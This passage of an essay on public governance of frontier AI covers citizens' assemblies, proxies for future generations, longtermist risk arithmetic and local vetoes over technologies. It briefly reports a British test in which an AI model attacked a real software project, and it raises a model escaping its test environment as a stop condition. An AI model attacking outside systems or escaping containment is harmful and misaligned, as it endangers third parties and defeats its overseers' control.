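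Landemore also acknowledges that the models combining the answers have biases. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. The companies would also control the models, and they have an interest in the result. Landemore hopes that having several models debate each other would leave a record for outsiders to check.

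The Google DeepMind experiment gives some idea of how people might feel about Landemore's first stage. Participants tried three methods. In one, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents. Most preferred to take part directly, and they liked the single model least, which is the method closest to Landemore's first stage. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

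Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people. An agent had more influence on the final budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Influence also depended on the underlying model, and agents based on Claude had the most. If real consultations worked this way, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, would get more of what they wanted. Giving everyone the same model and length limits would remove part of this advantage.

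Other researchers urge caution about AI-assisted deliberation in general. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports the idea but concedes that its components have worked in carefully designed settings and do not yet work reliably elsewhere. Micah Weinberg of the Carnegie Endowment argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern it.

The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which gained influence over decades. She suggests that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. This threat would do little to persuade the United States, whose companies design most of the best AI chips. Her opening questions do not cover how fast AI should be developed or how much risk is acceptable,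 though organisers could easily add both.

### An assembly as a witness that rivals trust

In a later essay, Landemore and Audrey Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both developers and governments. The assembly would aim to help rivals trust each other enough to slow AI development.

They describe the AI race as a "stag hunt", a situation in game theory where hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for the hare. In their comparison, the stag is a shared slowdown that leaves time to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead a company or country gains by racing ahead.

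Whether a country should slow down can depend on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 10*p* to it on average. This is more than 6 only if the country is more than 60% sure that its rival will slow down. Raising each country's confidence above that level is enough, so nobody has to force either one.

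Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Independent evaluators inside the companies could provide the verification. The assembly would be the witness, since its members would not work for any company or government in the race.

The argument depends on both countries preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down were worth 12 instead of 6, each country would do better to race no matter what it expected the other to do, and no witness could change that. President Trump's remark, quoted by Hendrix, that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests he sees the race this way. He might think differently if he believed the winner could also lose control of its AI, so evidence about that danger may matter more than evidence about the rival's conduct.

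The assembly would also struggle to be independent. Organisers would probably need Beijing's permission to recruit Chinese members by lottery, and American officials might doubt that those members could speak freely. The members also couldn't inspect a frontier model themselves and would rely on technical evaluators. A government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to trust an assembly that repeated their findings. The assembly would help more if it chose the evaluators and set the thresholds they used, because companies now do both.

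### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

The blogger Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that an assembly is well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It is a poor way to diagnose a technical incident, because that requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. Officials must also respond to emergencies quickly, but an assembly can help set limits in advance on what officials may do.

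The British test in which an AI model attacked a real software project shows why this division makes sense. Staff shut down every run within an hour of discovering the problem, which an assembly could not have done. But its members could have decided months earlier whether testers may expose strangers to attack in order to learn what a model can do. They could also have judged afterwards whether the institute's explanation was good enough.

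Values and technical facts are harder to separate when the question is how much risk to accept. Suppose an assembly allows a model only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a million. Nobody can measure that chance reliably, so whoever estimates it effectively decides whether the model is allowed. The assembly could keep more control by setting conditions that outsiders can check, such as requiring a developer to stop if a model escapes its test environment. It could also specify who must prove what when experts disagree.

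An assembly's limits would need an institution to apply them. According to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. The companies say they modelled it on the American financial industry's self-regulator, but Austin objects that, unlike that body, it has no public regulator overseeing it. The authority could adopt an assembly's limits, but without that oversight the companies could also drop them.

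Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a more permanent body, a council of 100 representative Americans serving two-year terms. After three months of training, they would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool that includes drafts by frontier developers. Members would have time to learn the subject but would only choose among texts written by others.

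The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the focus on temporary assemblies and argues that researchers should study the lasting groups through which citizens influence politics, and how AI might change them. The criticism is fair, because an assembly disbands after a few weekends and cannot punish a government that ignores it, whereas a union or campaign group can keep up the pressure. The two can work together if campaigners take up an assembly's proposals.

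### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring local assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international decisions about AI. The British organisation Connected by Data runs its interim secretariat, and the campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around events in Geneva, and at the end of that month published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies.

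Local groups need little permission to use the toolkit, so it could help include people in countries that have no frontier developer. If the groups all used the same question and evidence, organisers could also see whether they reached the same conclusion separately. A place at the UN would give Kenyans and Indonesians a way to address the governments whose companies expose them to risk. But the dialogue is only a forum for discussion and cannot order a developer to delay a model, so the citizens' track would let people be heard while leaving the power to refuse with governments and developers.

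## Representing people who are not yet born

A citizens' assembly can draw its members only from people who are alive, but a debt, a dam or a new technology may affect people born long afterwards. Proxy representation is an attempt to include them by having someone speak for people who cannot choose or dismiss a representative. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, applies the idea to public bodies that have regular access to a government or parliament and present to it what they take to be the interests of future people.

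People who are not yet born cannot choose a representative, tell her what they want, or vote her out, as voters can with a member of parliament. Someone alive today has to appoint her and judge her work, usually the same government or parliament whose short-sightedness she is supposed to correct.

A proxy for the unborn also knows less about the people they represent than other proxies do. An unconscious trauma patient's sister can recall what he used to say about risky treatments. Someone who will be born in 2150 has not yet said or wanted anything, so a proxy can represent her interests, meaning what would make her life go well or badly, but not her preferences. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, quotes a 2002 report in which New Zealand's environment commissioner makes the same distinction. The commissioner reasons that future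 wants may be hard to determine, but it is safe to assume that people will need food, clean water and energy.

Knowing only the interests of future people would leave many questions about AI unanswered. Whether people in 2100 would like machines to do most of the work is largely a matter of preference, and their preference may depend on whether they grew up with machines doing it.

### The case for giving them a voice

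Supporters of proxy representation use two arguments. The democratic argument starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that decision-makers should consider the interests of everyone a decision affects. Elections don't achieve this for future people, who can't vote. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls the resulting bias in the laws towards the present generation "presentism". The other argument is about justice. If each generation owes its successors something, such as enough resources to live decently, a proxy is a way to make it meet that obligation. Someone who doubts that people can have democratic rights before they exist can still accept this second argument.

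Thompson adds that presentism is partly good, because a democracy that attends to living citizens is less likely to sacrifice a whole generation to some distant goal, as religious zealots and revolutionaries have demanded. This is a reason to limit what a proxy can do, and it becomes important when the future population is in the quadrillions.

The hardest philosophical objection is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a government is deciding whether to use up groundwater or conserve it. The decision changes where people live and work, whom they meet, and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive under one policy would have existed under the other. A woman born into the dry country in 2200 therefore cannot complain that the government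 made her worse off, because if it had saved the water she would never have been born. As long as her life is worth living, the policy seems to have harmed nobody.

Parfit proposed a principle that counts against wasting the water. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This applies even when no particular person is made worse off. An essay on Philosophy News describes another reply, which is to give rights to future people as a type (human beings in general) rather than as particular individuals. School governors do something similar when they make safety rules for pupils who have not enrolled yet, since a fire escape is good for whichever children come. Other philosophers say that leaving anyone below a decent minimum is wrong even if that person would otherwise never have existed.

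These replies are good enough for most of a proxy's work, since a water shortage is bad for whoever lives through it, but they all depend on there being people in the future.

A more practical worry is that a proxy can present her own politics as the needs of the unborn, who cannot contradict her. Rose notes that the Welsh commissioner's 2020 report set targets for housing, public procurement and mental health under the recurring heading "What Future Generations Need". A commissioner with different politics might have called for lower public debt under the same heading.

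Shlomo Shoham, who held the equivalent post in Israel, had a partial answer. According to Rose, he aimed to keep the widest range of choices open to future people rather than work out their specific interests. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss likewise counts conserving options as one of the things each generation owes the next. People can agree more easily that an extinct species can't be brought back than on the right amount of public housing. But nobody can keep every option open, and the proxy's own values will affect which ones she defends.

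Other critics think proxies are unnecessary because living voters already care about their children and grandchildren. Some argue that people who do not exist cannot have interests, so all anyone can represent is the concern living people feel for their descendants. The usual reply is that this concern fades after two or three generations, and that people easily set it aside when acting on it costs money. A proxy might then be useful simply to remind voters of what they already believe. Japanese researchers have tested whether such a reminder changes people's decisions.

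### Asking people to speak from the future

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues call their approach Future Design. They ask some participants in a discussion to imagine that they live in the future and to argue for the people of that time.

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and two colleagues published a laboratory test in 2017. Participants sat in groups of three, and the groups played one after another, like generations. Each group discussed whether to take a larger or a smaller payment and then divided it. Taking the larger one reduced both payments offered to the next group. For example, if a group choosing between 36 and 27 takes the 27, the next group gets the same choice, but if it takes the 36, the next group must choose between 27 and 18. The first group gains 9 by taking the larger payment, but every later group loses 9. If every group takes the larger payment, it falls to zero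 by the fifth group.

In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to negotiate on behalf of the later generations. About 60% of these groups chose the smaller, sustainable payment, compared with 28% of the groups without such a member. The low rate in the other groups is evidence that people often don't look after their successors without prompting. But the successors here were strangers, and people might treat their own grandchildren better.

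The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried the method on real policy in 2015. Organisers asked some groups of residents to plan as people of the present and others as residents of 2060. The present-day groups mostly extended current concerns, such as childcare places. The 2060 groups took on harder, longer-term problems and thought more about what the town already had. The two kinds of group then negotiated a joint list of measures, and more than half of those came from the 2060 groups, as Keishiro Hara and colleagues reported in 2019.

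These results show that the role can change a discussion, but the proxy's job was unusually easy in the laboratory. Everyone knew from the rules exactly how much each choice would harm the next group, so the proxy only had to remind the others to care. People deciding about AI disagree about how much harm their choices would do. The participants also knew what the researchers had asked the proxy to do, and some may have gone along with it to be helpful. And the proxy had a third of the seats, far more than any real office for future generations has had.

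### Two strong offices that did not last

Rose searched the world's liberal democracies for bodies that represent people not yet born and found 25, of which 16 still existed. As far as Rose knows, the United States has never had one at national level. Nearly all of the 25 could give advice, but only four could force a government or parliament to deal with it. Israel's commissioner and Hungary's first ombudsman had the most instruments, and neither office survived in its original form.

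The Israeli parliament, the Knesset, created its Commissioner for Future Generations in March 2001. Its Speaker appointed the commissioner for five years from a shortlist drawn up by three members of parliament and three academics, and could dismiss him only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. The law gave him a place at several points in the making of other laws, as an account by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations explains:

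1. The Knesset sent him every bill, and its committees sent him the regulations that came before them.
2. He chose the ones that mattered for future generations, in any of a dozen fields, including technology.
3. The committee handling the bill had to invite him and allow him reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion.
4. A summary of his opinion went to the full parliament along with the bill.

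He could also demand documents from ministries and other state bodies, unless a minister judged that releasing them would endanger security, foreign relations or public safety.

The third step was the most powerful. The law did not let the commissioner reject a bill, but if the Knesset had to decide by a fixed date, the commissioner could prevent a decision by insisting on more time. Krajnyák describes this as an informal veto. Shoham knew that using it would make enemies. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him as writing that he rarely used the power, and only behind the scenes.

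Members of the Knesset still complained about the cost of the office and its interference in their work. One objected that it had not separated facts from judgements about "what is good and what is bad", again a charge of bias. Shoham's term ended in 2006 and nobody succeeded him. Krajnyák dates the abolition to 2007, while Rose notes that the law remained on the books for some time after the post fell vacant. The commissioner had been well protected against dismissal, but the members whose work he could delay were free to choose not to have a commissioner at all.

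Hungary's office began with much more goodwill. Parliament created it in November 2007 by "an almost unanimous vote", according to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2009*. It elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp to run the office for six years from May 2008. Fülöp could tell a company to stop illegally damaging the environment and, if it carried on, ask a court to make it stop. He could also bring cases before the Constitutional Court.

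In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), Fülöp says that the office handled about 200 substantial complaints a year and that its approach was "more pragmatic than philosophical". He spent little time imagining the wishes of the unborn. The office assumed that local communities knew their own environmental problems best, and that open discussion would filter out selfish, short-term interests. This made it partly a proxy for living people who lacked influence, and also gave it allies who proved important.

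In 2011 a new constitution replaced Hungary's four separate ombudsmen with one commissioner and two deputies, one of them for future generations. Fülöp says there was an attempt to abolish his office entirely, and that support from hundreds of campaign groups, churches and some politicians saved part of it. He had asked the Constitutional Court to review the change, but the new commissioner, who took over his powers and the case, did not want to continue it, so the court dismissed it.

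The deputy can investigate and advise, but must ask the commissioner to start proceedings or to go to the Constitutional Court. The deputy has none of the former powers against polluters. Krajnyák points out that Fülöp had seldom used them, so losing them may have changed less than it seems. The deputy has still had some success by persuasion. In 2018, in a case brought by the president, the court struck down a rule that would have allowed unlimited drilling of groundwater wells. Both the president's petition and the judgment used the deputy's arguments.

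Four of the nine independent guardians for future generations on Rose's list survive, compared with eight of the ten councils on which businesses, unions and campaigners sit together. These numbers are too small to show that strong offices are bound to fail, and two of the five lost guardians, in Hungary and Wales, had direct successors. It is safer to conclude that a proxy for future generations depends on living people who find her office useful, because she has no voters of her own to defend her.

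### Finland's committee and Wales's commissioner

Finland avoided conflict by giving its proxy almost no power. Parliament set up the Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are MPs from all the main parties. Once each parliamentary term, the government publishes a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. Otherwise it mostly chooses its own subjects. The Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page lists a 2025 study of humanoid robots up to the 2040s.

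The committee does not handle bills or budgets, and *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) describes the dilemma this creates. If the committee takes up disputed subjects such as immigration, its members will probably split along party lines, as they would on any other committee. They can think freely about uncontroversial subjects, but then nobody has much reason to listen to them.

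Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, measured one effect by comparing how members spoke in the main chamber before, during and after serving on the committee. With membership, roughly one more sentence in every 300 was about the future. The effect is real but very small, and it concerns speeches, which are easier to change than votes. Even so, Aceituno (2025), in *Parliamentary Committees for the Future*, reports that a growing number of parliaments are taking up this kind of work, and that Chile's Senate co-hosted the third world summit of such committees in January 2025.

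Wales took a middle course with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, and created a commissioner to advise and monitor them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, is best known for opposing the M4 relief road, a £1.4 billion motorway that the Welsh Government wanted to build around Newport. She argued that the road was a short-term, "20th century solution" that did not fit the Act, and welcomed its cancellation in June 2019 as a brave decision (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019).

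It is hard to say how much the commissioner contributed to the road's cancellation. A public inquiry had backed the road, but the cabinet had already decided in April that it could not afford it (BBC News, 2019). The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, also gave "very significant weight" to the damage to protected wetlands (quoted in Senedd Research, *Black route blocked*, 2019). Friends of the Earth had fought the scheme for years and had unsuccessfully taken the government to court over it. Since the government lacked the money and other opponents were making similar points, it might well have cancelled the road without a commissioner.

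The commissioner's strongest formal power is to review a public body, which must then cooperate and respond to the recommendations but does not have to follow them. The present commissioner, Derek Walker, told a committee of the Welsh parliament (the Senedd) that this was "not a strong power, but it is the strongest power that I have". Commissioners have used it twice in ten years. Howe told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough, which a count of reviews would not show.

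The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) examined the Act's first decade. It found good practice in some places, but progress was mixed and change across the whole system "elusive". Few members of the public knew about the Act, and nobody had used it successfully to challenge a public body's decision. The committee was particularly concerned about the commissioner's funding. The government gives his office about £1.6 million a year, and a change in accounting rules had stopped Walker from saving up for expensive reviews, so the government he monitors also controls whether he can afford to investigate it.

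Witnesses disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted the commissioner to have stronger powers, while health bodies and others feared that this would make public bodies defensive and lead them to merely comply. Two academics cited Israel as a warning. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges and having the Senedd appoint and fund the office. Wales has since elected a new government, which the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales expects to set new well-being objectives (*Cymru Can The Long View*, 2026). The Act's second decade may show whether a proxy can gain powers after ten years of being useful, a different route from Israel's.

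### A court ruling and a UN declaration

The most forceful decision in this field came from a court, without relying on a proxy. In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against the national climate law, several of them from teenagers and young adults. The law required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but did not properly regulate emissions after that. The judges used an estimate that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 and still do its share to limit global warming to 1.75°C. The law would have let the country emit nearly all of that by 2030. Emissions would then have had to fall so sharply that the state would need to restrict almost every part of people's lives.

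The court held that this violated the complainants' own freedom, because they would still be alive to suffer the restrictions. It ordered parliament to set rules for the years after 2030, and within months parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The constitution also obliges the German state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. But the judges said people not yet born do not hold fundamental rights, so nobody could have brought the case in their name. Krajnyák finds a similar pattern in other countries, where courts are more receptive when the claimants include children or young people.

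This route avoids the non-identity problem because the claimants already exist, and it has more binding force than any commissioner has had. However, it covers only harms within the lifetimes of today's children. The German judges could also base their calculations on a carbon budget, whereas no scientific body has worked out how much AI development a country can allow before 2030.

United Nations member states have made commitments to future generations but have not yet appointed anyone to represent them. The Secretary-General suggested a High Commissioner for Future Generations in a 2013 report, but Krajnyák found ten years later that nothing had come of it. In September 2024, member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which they promised to take the interests of later generations into account and to meet again during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028 to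 review progress. The declaration is not legally binding, and it only takes note of a proposal for a special envoy.

### What a proxy would ask for on frontier AI

Suppose a country with a leading AI developer did create a proxy and gave her the Israeli power of delay. A developer wants to train a model that has a small probability of causing human extinction. The proxy has to decide whether to delay the training.

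The proxy can object to a water shortage because it is bad for whoever lives through it, but she can't object to extinction in the same way, because nobody would be alive afterward. Parfit's principle doesn't help either, because it compares outcomes in which the same number of people live. Some philosophers hold that never being born is no loss to anyone. On that view extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the proxy has no future people to represent. Others count all the good lives that would never happen as an enormous loss. Parfit, one of them, thought the difference between a war that killed 99% of humanity and one that killed everyone was greater than the difference between peace and the first war.

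Häggström calculates the expected loss if those lives count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. That figure follows if the planet supports a billion people at a time for another billion years and each lives for a century (10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶). If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing all those lives, the expected loss is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰, or 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 when only people now alive are counted.

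Häggström does not rest his case on the larger figure, although he thinks that longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, "has a lot going for it". He gives several reasons:

- His doubts about the 8,000 figure apply with more force here, because adding the future makes the possible loss over a million times larger.
- Bostrom has other estimates, which assume that people settle distant galaxies or live as computer simulations. Some are so large that even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ produces trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks that crossing a street carries a greater risk than that of setting off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took these sums literally could hardly leave the house.
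- Critics have attacked both longtermism and the practice of counting hypothetical lives.
- The argument isn't needed. If AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030, he sees no point in arguing about people a million years away.

The last reason is the most persuasive, at least for someone who shares his view that the present danger is high. It matters less to someone who puts the risk at one in a million, for whom choosing between 8,000 and 10 billion could decide the question.

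A proxy who did use the larger figure would also have to delay almost anything. Bostrom made an argument of this kind in 2003. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a ten-year delay loses at most ten of those years, or one part in 100 million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million. By the same reasoning, lowering that chance by one percentage point would justify waiting ten million years. Thompson was glad that democracies avoid this kind of sacrifice. There would be 1.25 million future people for every person now alive, so the wishes of a patient who needs a new drug this year would count for very little.

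The proxy also wouldn't know whether the calculation favors a delay. A delay might give researchers time to make AI safe. It might also leave humanity without help against some other danger, as Aaronson fears, or let a more careless developer take the lead. Nobody can estimate such effects to within one part in 100 million. Her guess about them would determine the answer, and the 10¹⁶ people would only make that guess seem weightier.

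She could choose a nearer horizon, such as the end of 2100. At about 130 million births a year, some 9.6 billion people will be born by then, and a one-in-a-million risk of preventing all their lives is an expected loss of 9,600 lives, close to the figure for the living. So the horizon in the proxy's instructions could change the size of the loss by a factor of a million before anyone had discussed the model itself, and the future people cannot say which horizon they would prefer.

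Over the shorter term, delay mostly harms people alive today. If a cure for dementia arrives in 2045 instead of 2035, a man who develops the disease in 2036 may never benefit from it, but a woman born in 2060 will have it either way. People born later lose much more if the delay becomes permanent, or if slower growth leaves them poorer for decades. A proxy for them might therefore reasonably support a pause of a few years but oppose a ban with no end date.

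Shoham's rule of keeping choices open supports the same conclusion, since later generations can restart a postponed project but can't reverse an extinction. People can apply the rule without counting unborn lives or guessing what people in 2100 will enjoy. They do have to judge which steps are irreversible, and developers and their critics disagree about that too.

A proxy for people not yet born would add less on extinction, which the living already have the strongest reason to oppose on their own behalf, than on changes that suit the present generation and burden later ones. For example, people might gladly hand more and more decisions to AI systems because each step makes life easier. A citizens' assembly of contented users could approve every step, until their grandchildren no longer have the skills or the legal power to take those decisions back.

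## Places where the public could refuse a technology

Most of the procedures described so far let people speak but leave the decision to someone else. In a few places, though, residents or their local council could stop a technology. Their decisions test the common claims that lay people cannot judge technical risk and that people who can refuse a risk always will.

### A citizens' board on engineered DNA

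By the mid-1970s biologists could cut DNA out of one organism and join it to another's, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared creating a new disease by accident, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines for research it funded, with laboratory security levels from P1 to P4. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, the second most secure kind, in the crowded city of Cambridge, Massachusetts.

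The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings in June and July 1976. He asked the scientists to guarantee that there was no risk, which nobody could do. David Clem, a councillor, realised that he could not assess the danger himself, so he more usefully examined how the safety rules had been made. In a recording played in the Distillations podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), he argues that people with a vested interest in an activity should not also regulate it. Landemore and Tang make much the same objection to AI evaluators engaged by the labs.

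Cambridge could refuse recombinant DNA experiments because Massachusetts towns had broad powers to prohibit anything that might cause sickness (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). In July the city council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research*, and it later extended the halt. It also asked for a board of residents to study the risk.

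The city manager, James Sullivan, chose members from different backgrounds, including a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor. Writing for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had decided against mixing supporters and opponents because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also decided against a panel of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists and few of them were neutral.

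The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's. The next month the council voted down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's rules, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Experiments that needed P4 security stayed banned. The city's rules also covered privately funded work, which the NIH guidelines did not.

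### How well the board judged the risk

Scientists on both sides thought the board had done well. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, praising the members' "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed.

The board's main addition to the NIH rules shows that its members understood the details. They required scientists doing P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. They took the idea from a University of Michigan study and wanted the requirement because NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3. Meselson, an expert who favoured the research, thought this stricter than necessary, but NIH did relax its rules within a few years. By then Harvard no longer needed its special laboratory and turned the space into offices.

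Cambridge Day (2026) reports that nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research in the 50 years since. This fits the board's decision to let the work continue, but as Hansson's bridge example showed, a good outcome cannot prove that a decision was sound. The board had said that scientists must prove the research safe "beyond all reasonable doubt", yet *One city's concern*, a 1977 press report, says the members concluded that nobody properly knew the risks or the advantages. This left a gap in the board's reasoning, because nobody can prove that an unknown risk is small. The members seem to have asked instead whether the precautions would contain an accident, a question they were better able to answer.

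They also missed the danger of deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. The geneticist George Church, who worked in the field at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate "completely ignored" it. Scientists at Asilomar had already framed the problem as one of accidents, and the city had asked the board only about public health in Cambridge. Lay people who learn a subject from experts can easily overlook the same risks the experts do.

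A single board is enough to show that lay people can judge technical risk well when they have months to study, can question experts who disagree, and have a fairly specific question to answer. It cannot show how often they do so, because it is only one case and an official chose its members instead of drawing them by lottery.

### Towns that could refuse nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for around 100,000 years. Several places have had the chance to refuse an underground store for it, or a related facility.

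| Place | Who decided | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storuman, Sweden | Residents, 1995 | 71% against | The waste company looked elsewhere |
| Malå, Sweden | Residents, 1997 | 54% against | The waste company looked elsewhere |
| Nidwalden, Switzerland | Residents of the canton, 1995 and 2002 | Against, both times | The country abolished the cantonal veto |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Municipal council, 2000 | 20–7 in favour | Parliament ratified the project in 2001 |
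| Nevada, United States | State governor, 2002 | Against | Congress overrode the refusal |
| Oskarshamn, Sweden | Municipal council, 2018 | In favour of a plant to seal the fuel in canisters | The project went ahead |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Municipal council, 2020 | 38–7 in favour | Construction began in 2025 |

Sweden first tried to choose a site for nuclear waste without asking anyone. In the early 1980s the nuclear industry drilled test holes around the country to find the best rock. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007) recounts that residents protested at most of the sites. At Kynnefjäll, on the west coast, they guarded the roads day and night for almost 20 years, and nobody ever drilled there. In 1992 the industry's waste company, SKB, wrote to all 286 municipalities asking whether any would allow a preliminary study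 and promising that they could withdraw afterwards.

Two towns in northern Sweden, Storuman and Malå, agreed to be studied as possible sites for nuclear waste and then voted to withdraw. SKB complained that 55% of Storuman's voters had made up their minds when they first heard of the plan, so their attitudes were "based on emotions". The report argues that SKB had also considered both towns suitable before it studied them. Many residents had asked why the north should store waste when all the reactors were in the south. SKB's studies never addressed this question, and its engineers had no special authority to answer it.

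SKB then turned to towns that already had nuclear facilities. Oskarshamn deliberated for 17 months before agreeing even to a preliminary study. Swedish law gave Oskarshamn and Östhammar a veto over the final application, as World Nuclear News explains in *Swedish municipality gives approval for fuel repository*, although the government could override a refusal in exceptional cases. Both councils approved the application. Östhammar's residents seem to have agreed with their council, since 82% of respondents to a local poll that year supported the plan, according to *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*. In Finland, Eurajoki's council approved a similar project, and the national nuclear regulator has since found that it meets the safety requirements for an operating licence, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review*.

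Nevada had much less control. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain the only site that the federal government would study. The law let the state's governor object, which he did in 2002, but Congress could override him with a majority vote in each house, and did. Nevada kept fighting, the Obama administration abandoned the project, and the United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from its power stations. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland's federal government deleted the cantonal veto from the law after voters in central Switzerland had twice rejected a nuclear waste store. A national government can take back a local veto, just as Israel's parliament could abolish its commissioner for future generations.

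These cases show that a veto does not always lead to refusal. The power to refuse may even make people more willing to negotiate. *Siting Controversial Facilities* (1992), an article by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman in the periodical Consensus, argues that saying "maybe" is less risky for a community that can still say "no" later. Oskarshamn's long negotiation and Nevada's resistance after Congress settled on its site both fit this argument.

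Eurajoki and Östhammar were unusual places, however. Jalonen (2014) attributes Eurajoki's decision to jobs, familiarity with nuclear plants and the trust those plants had earned. *Community divided* (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen, 2010) discusses a less flattering explanation, that a small, remote municipality depends heavily on a powerful industry. A council is less free to use its legal right to refuse when the applicant is the municipality's main employer.

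Asking for volunteers can also conflict with finding the safest site. After the protests, SKB stopped looking for the best rock and argued that many places were good enough, while the safety regulators wanted a more systematic search. Even a council with a veto may be less cautious than its critics. MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* (2020) reports that when Östhammar voted, some councillors asked why it would not wait for the results of an experiment on how the waste canisters would corrode. No council could consult the people who will live above the waste in 10,000 years.

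### Two answers in the Florida Keys

In 2016 the British company Oxitec wanted to release three million genetically modified male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a community of about 1,000 people near Key West. The males' offspring would die young, reducing the number of mosquitoes that spread dengue and Zika. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control Board, which has five elected members, had the power to decide, but it held two advisory votes first.

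Key Haven, where residents would live among the released mosquitoes, rejected the trial by 65% to 35%. The rest of the county, where people might benefit from a successful trial in Key Haven, supported it by 58% to 42% (WLRN, 2016). Neither result is obviously the community's answer, because the outcome depended on which boundary was used, and the board had drawn both.

The ballot wording favored the trial, describing its purpose as suppressing "an invasive mosquito that carries mosquito-borne diseases" and mentioning no risks, according to Contagion Live's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida* (2016). Supporters also put up signs and sent mailers. Key Haven still voted against the trial, and the board's chairman told KFF Health News (2016) that he thought its voters had received bad information about safety. He expected the board to find another site in the county.

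Most of the board's members had promised to respect the vote, Cayman Compass reported, and Key Haven did not get the mosquitoes. Unlike the villagers near Target Malaria's site in Burkina Faso, Key Haven's residents had a recorded vote, but their refusal worked only because officials chose to honour it. It also protected only Key Haven. In 2021 Oxitec released a newer strain on other islands in the Keys, without a new referendum there.

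### Two refused climate experiments

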